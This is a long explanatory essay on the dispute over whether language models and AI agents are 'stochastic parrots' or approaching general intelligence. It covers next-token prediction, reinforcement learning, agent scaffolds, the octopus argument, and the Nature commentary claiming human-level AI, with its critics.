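# Glorified autocomplete or a step toward AGI: the dispute over how to interpret what AI agents do

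## How language models and agents produce their behaviour

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use such models. Developers also run the models as agents, with software that calls the model in a loop and uses its output to operate tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents write programs, answer messages and post on forums with little human involvement, and people who watch the same agents disagree about how to interpret what they do.

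The autocomplete view is that models recombine patterns of text without understanding or reasoning. Its best-known name is "stochastic parrot". The AGI view is that current models already have artificial general intelligence or are on the way to it. This usually means competence at about human level across most cognitive tasks, though people dispute that definition. The role-play view is that a model produces the behaviour of a character that fits the context, so what it writes is weak evidence about the model itself.

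The two sides mostly agree on how language models and agents work, but they disagree about what follows from it. The most familiar slogan in the dispute, that these systems only predict the next word, is partly right.

### Next-token prediction

Models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way to create them. A program finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, gives that pair its own symbol, and repeats. Most common words become single tokens, and the vocabulary has on the order of ten thousand entries.

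For any stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Suppose the text so far is "The ice in the glass began to" and the model gives "melt" a probability of 0.80, "crack" 0.15 and "sing" 0.05. These numbers are invented, and a real model would spread a little probability over thousands of other tokens. If the model then gives "slowly" a probability of 0.30 after "melt", the continuation "melt slowly" has probability 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. To produce text, software picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. It can draw the token at random according to the probabilities or always take the most likely one, as *Looking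 beyond the next token* (2025) sets out. In this example, random draws would pick "sing" about one time in twenty.

This formula applies to any source of text, including a human novelist, because the product rule is an identity of probability theory. It therefore can't settle the argument, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. It doesn't specify how the network gets from the context to 0.80 for "melt". The network might rely on how often certain words occur together, or on a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world works, in this case ice and warm rooms.

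### What developers train the models to do

Developers set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, in several stages. The first is pre-training, where the only goal is to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. Baptista and colleagues put the collection for Meta's LLaMA-3 models at about 15 trillion tokens. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next word in the sentence about the ice was "melt", the penalty is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22; if it was "crack", the penalty is about 1.90. The total penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies in the text.

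After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on prompts paired with good answers. The objective is usually the same as in pre-training, as Baptista and colleagues point out, and only the data differ. The model is therefore still imitating text, but now the text has been selected by people as a good example.

Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model generates whole responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For general conversation, the score typically comes from a second model that developers have fitted to human preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer or run the tests, and researchers call these scores "verifiable rewards". *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) defines the next-token prediction objective as a sum of log-probabilities over tokens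 in an existing text, and the reinforcement learning objective as the average reward of responses the model generates. The only existing text in the reinforcement learning objective is the question and the answer key.

A toy case shows what this does to the probabilities. Take a hard competition problem and three words with which a response might open, again with invented numbers:

| Opening word | Probability after imitation | What tends to follow | Final answer correct |
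|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.70 | an immediate answer | 10% |
| By | 0.20 | a quoted theorem | 30% |
| First | 0.10 | a worked solution | 60% |

The average success rate is 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.19. An algorithm that favours responses with above-average rewards will make "First" and "By" more likely and "The" less likely, regardless of which word human authors prefer. "First" becomes more likely because of what tends to follow it hundreds of tokens later. If its probability ends up at 0.9, that is no longer an estimate of how often a human writer would use the word there.

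*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported a very clean case of this. The researchers took a pre-trained model, skipped fine-tuning, and rewarded only a correct final answer and a fixed layout, with no constraint on the reasoning in between. During training, the accuracy of this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor, when the researchers took the most common answer among several attempts. The responses also grew much longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, in passages where the model broke off and went back over an earlier step. The researchers had given it no worked examples of that habit.

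The standard objective for learning from human preferences penalises a model for drifting away from its earlier version, and DeepSeek's objective did too. But DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty can't have kept the model very close to human text. On the other hand, reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces occasionally, and DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of the problems before this training began. A defender of the autocomplete view can therefore fairly reply that the training built on responses learned by imitation.

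A language model produces its output one token at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the text before it. "It predicts the next word" describes that process but now leaves out part of what developers trained the system to do. Some of the training selected for answers that pass a check, so a token can now be likely because it leads to such an answer.

The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called a "chain of thought". It works like scratch paper. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 independent experts, illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube"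 and then justified that answer for every line of the riddle. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on the coffee bean. Just before concluding, however, it wrote that the pencil and the candle fit well, and gave a reason that, if anything, counts against them.

### The agent loop and the scaffold

An agent needs software around the model to give it instructions, tools, memory and a schedule. This software is called the scaffold, though benchmark reports usually call it a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Agents generally follow the same basic pattern.

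Say a user asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the folders in which the agent may write, the current directory and, at the end, the user's request. The model then generates tokens that form either a final message or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool. The first output might be a request to run a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again on the longer text. The next output might be a request to edit the file. The cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls and stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another request.

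The model only emits tokens, and the scaffold turns them into actions on files and websites. What an agent can do therefore depends on the permissions people gave it as well as on the model. In Codex, the scaffold also provides continuity by resending the whole history with every call. When the history grows too long for the context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can handle, the scaffold substitutes a shorter replacement. The loop is more than a wrapper around a text predictor because developers also use reinforcement learning to train models for tool use, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes. A model may therefore have had a good deal of practice with tools before it is used in an agent.

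Some scaffolds keep an agent running when nobody is using it. The open-source scaffold OpenClaw does this and gives its agents their own workspace, files and memory, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a research group that has deployed several. The agents' memory is largely notes in files, which the scaffold can place in later prompts.

An OpenClaw agent's activity between conversations comes from a timer. According to the documentation, the scaffold by default sends the model a fixed prompt every 30 minutes, or every hour with certain kinds of login. The prompt contains instructions to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md if it exists, follow it strictly, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The scaffold normally drops that reply, so an owner who has switched on delivery sees only the model's other replies.

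One use the documentation lists for this timer is an occasional daytime message asking the owner "anything you need?" A person who received it without knowing about the timer could easily take it for initiative, or even concern. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an owner can ask the agent to rewrite HEARTBEAT.md, and part of the model's instructions then comes from its own earlier output. It can then be hard to tell from the outside who started a given behaviour.

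### Performance, process and meaning

Arguments about agents often conflate three questions: whether the outputs match human performance, whether the process that produces them resembles human reasoning, and whether the words mean anything to the system.

A program could store every past AIME problem with its answer. Given any of those problems, it would print the right answer at once, and on that set it would beat nearly every human competitor. It would do this by comparing strings of characters, without working through the problems as a competitor does or understanding what a word like "triangle" means.

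A program that only looks up stored answers would fail on a new problem. Evaluators have good reason to prefer new problems, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names data contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, as one cause of misleading benchmark scores. But success on new problems would rule out only stored answers, and many other processes that look nothing like human reasoning could still produce the right number.

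Performance is the easiest of the three to measure, but it varies by task. Based on evidence up to December 2025, the same assessment calls the abilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that a system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. This matters for any claim about AGI because the definition requires breadth. Someone can still argue for the AGI view on performance alone, while the autocomplete view is mainly a claim about process and meaning, so the two sides can disagree even if they accept all the same test scores.

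DeepSeek's experiment gives some reason for caution in treating a chain of thought as evidence of how a model reaches its answer, even though it reads like someone thinking. The reward depended on the final answer and the layout, so nothing in the training required the text in between to be a faithful record of how the network reached that answer. The chains sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When the researchers built the later model, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language, and performance fell slightly. It seems that the text that helps a model most is not quite the text that people find easiest to follow. The process could still be like human reasoning, since people's accounts of their own thinking are also imperfect, but the text's resemblance to human thinking needs support from other evidence.

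The question about meaning is whether "coffee" in a model's output refers to coffee or is a mark that the model has only ever related to other marks. This is the hardest of the questions, partly because people disagree about what would count as an answer. On the role-play view, a model could fully understand a word and still use it to write a character's lines. If an agent posts that it is tired of its owner, showing that it understands the word "tired" would not show that anyone is tired.

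## The octopus argument and the claim that language models are stochastic parrots

The best-known argument that a word like "coffee" means nothing to a language model is older than ChatGPT. In 2020, when researchers had begun to write that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understand" sentences, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. Most of the theory behind the autocomplete view comes from this paper.

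### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. They type messages to each other on telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, joined by an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time O can predict B's replies to A with great accuracy, and notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. But O has never seen a coconut, and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects.

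O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the messages only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can't build the catapult. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but if so, Bender and Koller argue, A alone has given the reply its meaning.

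Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks O how to make a weapon out of them. O can't give any useful advice and would fail the test at this point, but the bear eats A before she notices the deception. Bender and Koller also entered A's plea for help into GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

### The argument step by step

"Form" here covers anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the intents that people use them to convey:

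$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

The set $E$ contains expressions, the set $I$ contains communicative intents, and $M$ contains every pair $(e, i)$ in which a speaker can use $e$ to convey $i$. Understanding means getting from $e$ to $i$, which takes more than knowing dictionary definitions. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat. Communicative intents are about something outside language, which can be abstract, such as bank accounts or a computer's file system.

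With those definitions, the argument runs as follows:

- Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
- The text on which a language model trains contains only forms.
- A learner can't recover a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
- Therefore, a system trained only on text can't learn meaning.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about one-sided data, which Bender and Koller illustrate with a second thought experiment. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but giving it no examples of what the programs do when they run. The model is then asked to run one. They call this test ridiculous and say that is the point, because the training data lacks what the model would need.

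They also point out that children don't learn a language from passive exposure to television. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German programmes, for example, did not learn German. This supports their argument less than it appears to, because television gave those children pictures as well as words, so they had more than form and still failed, while language models learned to write fluent German mainly from text. How children learn seems to be a poor guide to what a very different learner can do.

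### Stochastic parrots and the reader's contribution

The position got its name from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of the paper is about the costs and harms of ever larger models, including the biases they absorb from web text. In a passage on why people take a model's output for meaningful text, the four call a language model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, like the random draw of a token.

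"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" relied on the octopus paper for its theory. There was also experimental evidence. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but Bender and Koller reported that its score fell to chance once researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that particular words no longer gave away the answers. This is good evidence about BERT on that test, though it doesn't settle how later models work.

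The description of language models as stochastic parrots goes further than the octopus argument supports. It says that models stitch text together haphazardly, but O generalises across patterns and composes sentences that B never sent. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also denies that generated text is grounded in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a fair reason to doubt that a model is trying to communicate, but it gives little reason to conclude that the network has no internal representation of, say, a game board. Laboratory studies have since looked for such representations directly.

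Bender and her co-authors also claimed that the coherence of a model's text is "in the eye of the beholder". People work out what a writer means by guessing what the writer knows, believes and wants, even if they have never met the writer. They do the same with text from a model, and so imagine an author who isn't there. The paper describes a case in which this did harm. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Readers who can't check the original can't tell from such fluent output that it contains an error.

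The habit of reading a mind into a program's output is called the ELIZA effect, after a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules. For example, a rule might turn "I am worried about my exam" into "How long have you been worried about your exam?" by changing the pronouns and adding a stock opening. People formed attachments to ELIZA even when they knew it was a program. The feeling that a chatbot understands is therefore poor evidence that it does, but it is not evidence against understanding either, since people would presumably feel the same about a system that did understand.

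The claim that readers supply the coherence fits conversations and forum posts much better than work that another program can check. When an agent's code passes its tests, that success doesn't depend on a generous reader.

Bender restated both claims in 2026. In El País' interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she said that models only manipulate form and that readers reflexively look for an author's intention. In a later interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said that people imagine a mind behind the text because human writers draw on context and knowledge, but that a model's text has no mind behind it. She also blamed design, because companies chose to have chatbots use "I" when there is no self inside the system, and to show the moving dots that messaging apps display while another person is typing. She suggested that people say they enter text into ChatGPT,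 not that they talk to it.

Her point about design holds whatever one thinks about meaning, because the dots would suggest a person typing even if the model understood every word. Her claim that there is no mind needs a separate argument, and since 2020 she has offered the argument about form.

### How the parrot became autocomplete

Autocomplete is the feature on a phone that suggests the next word. The comparison fits older language models, which predicted each word from only the few words before it, usually five or fewer. But *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* itself distinguishes those models from transformers, a newer type of network that takes in far longer passages and produces text that seems coherent over several paragraphs.

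The phrase "stochastic parrot" spread well beyond research after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Weil introduced general readers to the octopus argument in a profile of Bender for New York magazine. By 2026, the newspapers that interviewed Bender were explaining the term as a kind of repetition. El País described models that repeat their training data probabilistically, and El Español described a chatbot that has learned to repeat whatever is most likely without understanding any of it.

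By then it was often unclear which argument people meant. According to Singal, in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, the researcher David Manheim complained that people kept repeating "stochastic parrot" without specifying an argument, and wrote a paper to sort out the candidates. Salvaggio (2026) reports that Bender and Mitchell both published updates in 2026, and in a close reading of the passage calls the parrot "an increasingly contested analogy".

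The slogan suggests that a model only repeats likely phrases and so can't do anything new. That is a bad description of systems that developers have rewarded for correct answers, and it would be a bad description even of the octopus. The narrower claim in the 2021 paper is that the output carries no communicative intent, and that readers mistake it for the words of someone who is accountable for them. This claim may still hold despite both objections, because a model could prove a new theorem and, on Bender's definition, mean nothing by it.

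### Meaning as a word's role among other words

One reply rejects the premise that meaning requires something outside language. Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning is largely its role among other words, including the inferences people draw with it. Someone who knows that Tuesday follows Monday, comes once a week and is usually a working day knows most of what there is to know about the word "Tuesday", and people don't learn this by having a Tuesday pointed out to them. Text contains many such relations, so a model could learn them from it. In the blog post *polly wants a better argument*, segyges objects that the whole technical argument rests on one claim about what meaning is, and that it would be irrelevant even if true.

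Bender and Koller expected this objection. They say they made their definition as general as they could, and that relations among words are only more structure inside language. An account that stops there leaves out language's purpose of conveying intents to other people. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters.

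The role account works well for "Tuesday" or "prime number" and badly for "coconut", but the two kinds of word may not be entirely separate. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay on the debate, imagines that O has learned from text where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out. O then comes ashore, and A demonstrates what "light", "warm", "saturated" and their opposites mean. O can now apply "lavender" correctly without ever having been shown anything lavender. The essay concludes that O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

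Bender partly accepted this. In the online discussion of her paper, which the essay quotes, she allowed that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle learn a lot by combining it with the structure of language. If so, text could supply much of what a learner needs, and the argument would show only that the learner also needs some connection to the world. Nobody in the exchange could say how large that connection has to be.

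### Text as a trace of the world

The claim about one-sided data faces a different objection, that text carries traces of whatever caused people to write it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have both argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding what produced it. Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel in which the next word, on the last page, is the murderer's name. A reader who has followed the clues has a far better chance of predicting it than one who only counts how often each name appears in the book.

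Statisticians often infer unseen causes from their effects. Suppose a diary records only "umbrella" or "sunglasses" for each day. A hidden Markov model, a standard tool that assumes an unobserved state behind each observation, could find from the diary that there are two kinds of day, how long spells of each tend to last and how often each goes with an umbrella. It would have learned a good deal about the weather from the diary alone. It still couldn't tell which of its two states is the rainy one, but a single bit of information would settle that. With $k$ states there are $k!$ ways of matching them to the world, so the matching takes at most $\log_2 k!$ bits, or about 22 bits for ten states. *To Dissect an Octopus* uses these models to make the same point, but cautions that they rely on a very strong assumption, because the learner is told in advance what kind of hidden structure to look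 for.

The Java example is useful to the critics too. Real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a function should return. Suppose a function f doubles a number and adds one, and a test begins "assertEquals(f(20),". The next value should be 41. To predict such values reliably for new functions and new numbers, a model has to work out what the code does. Bender and Koller knew about unit tests and replied that a developer would first have to equip the learner to identify and interpret them. The essay answers, convincingly, that nobody has to do this, because the tests are part of the text the model learns to predict. It also acknowledges that programmers choose which cases to test, so a model might learn their habits instead of the rules of Java.

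Bender and Koller also defend their argument more generally, saying that O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies because people constantly form new intents about a changing world. But this also supports the other side, because no system can memorise infinitely many pairs. One that keeps predicting well in new situations must be using something more compact, and a model of what produces the text is an obvious candidate.

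The argument from prediction also has a gap, because it concerns very good prediction and real models are imperfect. Superficial cues may account for most of their success, as they did with BERT. Text also gives a distorted picture of the world. Writers mention black sheep out of proportion to their numbers because ordinary sheep aren't worth mentioning, so even a perfect predictor would predict what people write rather than what is true. The argument gives a good reason to expect some modelling of the world in a system that predicts well, but it doesn't show how much any particular model has.

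### Images, tools and feedback

Other critics accept the definition of meaning but deny that current systems see only form. Bender and Koller mostly agreed in advance, since they define a language model as a system trained only on string prediction and say their argument does not apply to systems further trained on data that go beyond form. They had modest data in mind, such as pairs of sentences labeled by whether one follows from the other. They also thought that photographs paired with text, or records of interaction, could teach a system some meaning. Developers have since trained models on captioned images and on rewards for code that runs, so the octopus argument as originally stated doesn't cover those models.

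Agents are an even clearer exception. Bender and Koller list computer file systems among the things that intents can be about. An agent that asks for a README file gets its real contents, or an error if the name is wrong, so the word "README" is connected to something outside the text. A defender can correctly answer that the result arrives as more tokens. But Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to interpret unit tests has "partial grounding", and a live file system provides more grounding than that. A file system doesn't ground the word "coconut" in the same way, so grounding has to be judged word by word.

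Defenders can still argue that language models lack communicative intent. In a footnote, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes such intent from software that steers a model's output towards a chosen style or topic. It suggests that one test is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That is a reasonable question about a chatbot that gives medical advice, but it is mostly about law and institutions, and better training wouldn't change the answer.

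### Whether the argument rules out any behaviour

In 2020, Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". The philosopher John Searle, by contrast, grants in his Chinese Room argument that a person who doesn't know Chinese could follow rule books to answer questions in it as well as a real speaker. Bender and Koller denied that a system could get that far from form alone. They wrote, for example, that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

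That example failed the same year, when the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of their prompts on GPT-3, which OpenAI had also trained only to predict text. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. The advice is weak evidence, because advice on wildlife almost certainly appeared in the training data. The arithmetic is harder to dismiss, especially since DeepSeek's model could solve some competition problems before any reinforcement learning.

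The general claim survived because it requires only that some test exist that would expose the learner. Koller said in the online discussion that unrestricted communication would "eventually" do so. That prediction has no deadline, so no number of passed tests can refute it. Bender said that the point was what is missing from O's input, and not really whether O could fool A. The paper's treatment of translation is similar. Some programs learn translation from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

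When a system passes a test, it is sometimes correct to conclude that the test was flawed. In 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), what to conclude if a statistical system passed it. "Then the WSC is not the test we thought it was," she replied. Systems later scored over 90%, and researchers found flaws that made the test easier than its designers had hoped. But *To Dissect an Octopus* warns that anyone who gives this answer every time has stopped taking evidence into account.

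Bender and Inie (2026) go further in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, writing that even the most flawless execution of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. This is much closer to Searle's position than to the octopus argument, and it doesn't predict that a system will fail at any task. The performance evidence behind a commentary in Nature that credits current AI with human-level intelligence therefore can't refute it. It is reasonable as a view about how to use the word "intelligent", but people who hold it can't cite a model's mistakes as support, because they would say the same about a model that made none.

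## The claim in Nature that AI already has human-level intelligence

In February 2026 Nature published an invited commentary that reached almost the opposite conclusion to Bender's. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes and called the evidence clear. The four authors are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen. They defend the AGI view almost entirely on performance, so their case depends heavily on how much performance can establish.

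### The standard people apply to each other

The commentary starts from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. It restates this as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", where breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within them. It bases what counts as sufficient on paradigm cases, which are examples that almost everyone would classify the same way. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even though it calculates better than any person. The commentary accepts that any exact threshold is arbitrary, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

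Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, also writes that it doesn't treat perfection or mastery of every field as necessary for general intelligence, because no individual person has either. Nor does it require a human-like design or superhuman abilities.

Chen and colleagues base much of their argument on the view that machines' understanding should be judged in the same way as people's. People judge whether someone else understands by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their head.

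That sounds fair, but the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that people know more about each other than how they behave. They know that the other person has a human brain, so similar answers probably come from a similar process. In his comparison, a glance is normally enough to tell a shopper that an apple grew on a tree, but not once the shopper knows that many people have been making imitation apples. The objection seems right. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly count the cats in a photograph, but the same inference is much riskier for a model. This is a reason to test models on more things, including easy ones, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

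The commentary sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test demands. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment, also at San Diego, in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real humans. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier is for revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to the commentary, the best models meet the first two tiers, and demanding the third would be unfair because hardly any people meet it.

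The conversation result is the weakest part of this evidence, given the ELIZA effect. A machine that judges pick as the human more often than they pick real people is better at seeming human than people are, which is a questionable measure of intelligence. The expert tier is much better evidence because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the reader feels about its author.

### Functionalism and the giant table

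The argument relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role and not by what it is made of. A functionalist would define pain as the state that bodily damage typically causes and that leads to wincing, complaints and a desire for it to stop. On this view, anything in a state with that role is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. The commentary applies the idea to intelligence, which it calls "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates".

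People often confuse functionalism with behaviourism, the view that only behaviour counts. An old counterexample that Maudlin raised shows why the difference matters here. It involves a vastly larger version of the program that stores old AIME answers, with a table of every possible conversation up to some length and a sensible reply to each. A machine that looked up its replies in this table would converse perfectly, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. A behaviourist has to call it intelligent, but a functionalist doesn't, because its only inner step is retrieval and nothing in it plays the role of a belief or an inference.

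Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants this but considers it irrelevant. If an unintelligent system could produce the right outputs in principle, he argues, it is an open question how small such a system could be, and he thinks language models have shown that it can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

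Chen and colleagues describe intelligence as a functional property but test for it as behaviourists would. The best way to reconcile the two is to treat behaviour as evidence of how a system works inside, and their references to accumulating evidence suggest that they would accept this. The objection that a giant lookup table could pass the same tests then loses most of its force, because a real system that handles new problems can't be a lookup table. But studies of a model's internals would also become evidence, and they could count against the claim that AI already has human-level intelligence.

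### How the authors answer the usual objections

According to Johnson, the authors take the parrot objection to imply that models must fail on truly new problems. Success at olympiads is evidence against that prediction because the organisers set new problems every year. It isn't evidence against the octopus argument's claim about meaning.

Some readers thought that the commentary dismissed the parrot objection too quickly. In the discussion under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter said there are strong theoretical reasons to believe that models only interpolate (fill in between examples they have seen) and can't extrapolate beyond them, but added that most of what people do, including most science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction breaks down for data with very many features. For example,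 if a new example has a 99% chance of falling within the range of the training data on each of 1,000 independent features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. By that standard nearly everything a model does is extrapolation, so calling a task extrapolation doesn't show that models can't do it.

The authors answer some of the other objections better than others. Critics say that models lack a world model. The authors reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. By that definition, whether a system has a world model depends only on its answers, so the giant table would have one too. The definition leaves open whether a language model uses an internal representation to produce its answers, which is what most researchers want to know.

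The authors reject the objection that models can't be intelligent without a body. They argue that people would consider a disembodied alien speaking over the radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that their own definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks that a human can do. If those tasks include controlling a body, a system without one doesn't meet their definition. They could reply that motor control isn't a cognitive task, but then they would need to say what "cognitive" means.

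They admit that current models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. But they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. A commenter on Leiter Reports replied that general intelligence does require it, because nobody has specified the task in an unfamiliar situation, so a generally competent system has to work out what is worth doing. This is a good argument that such a system would be more capable. Another commenter suggested that the lack of independent goals is mostly a product choice, because companies want predictable models.

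The Nature article also compares models' false statements, or hallucinations, with people's false memories and biases. A reader on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that others could check this against her mistakes, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This may be the most useful of the objections because researchers can measure how predictable a model's errors are. It also concerns performance, so it can't be dismissed as prejudice.

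### Benchmarks and the older definition of intelligence

None of the four authors joined the Daily Nous discussion under their own names, so the commentary has to serve as their answer to the published replies. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sent Nature a short response, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three argue that success on individual tasks is not general intelligence, and that recent claims of AGI depend on weakening the definition of the term.

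For the original meaning they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's formula for the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more.

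With three environments of 1, 2 and 3 bits, weighted 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, an agent that earns 0.6 in each scores 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525. A specialist that earns 1 in the 2-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. The formula rewards breadth here, as Marcus and his co-authors want, but a specialist in the 1-bit environment scores 0.5 and beats a generalist that earns 0.5 everywhere, which scores about 0.44. The ranking therefore depends on the weights. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a similar point on Daily Nous, where he doubted that anything could be a universal intelligence in this sense unless some way of weighting the problems is objectively correct.

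This definition supports the three critics less than they suggest. It gives a score but sets no threshold for general intelligence, so a system can't meet or miss "the original standards". Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The definition also measures only results, so the giant table would score very well, yet the critics go on to fault Chen and colleagues for judging by behaviour and ignoring mechanisms.

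Their evidence is better than their account of the history. They cite medical studies in which models kept answering accurately when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the data. If a model gives the right diagnosis without the information a doctor would need, it probably reached the answer some other way, and the score overstates what it can do in a clinic. In another study, people and models judged the reliability of news sources and often gave similar final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the material.

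Marcus and his co-authors present this as a case of different processes producing similar outputs. But confidence is an output too, and the researchers found the difference by observing behaviour more closely. The finding is good evidence that the models lacked a skill that matters for judgment, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at.

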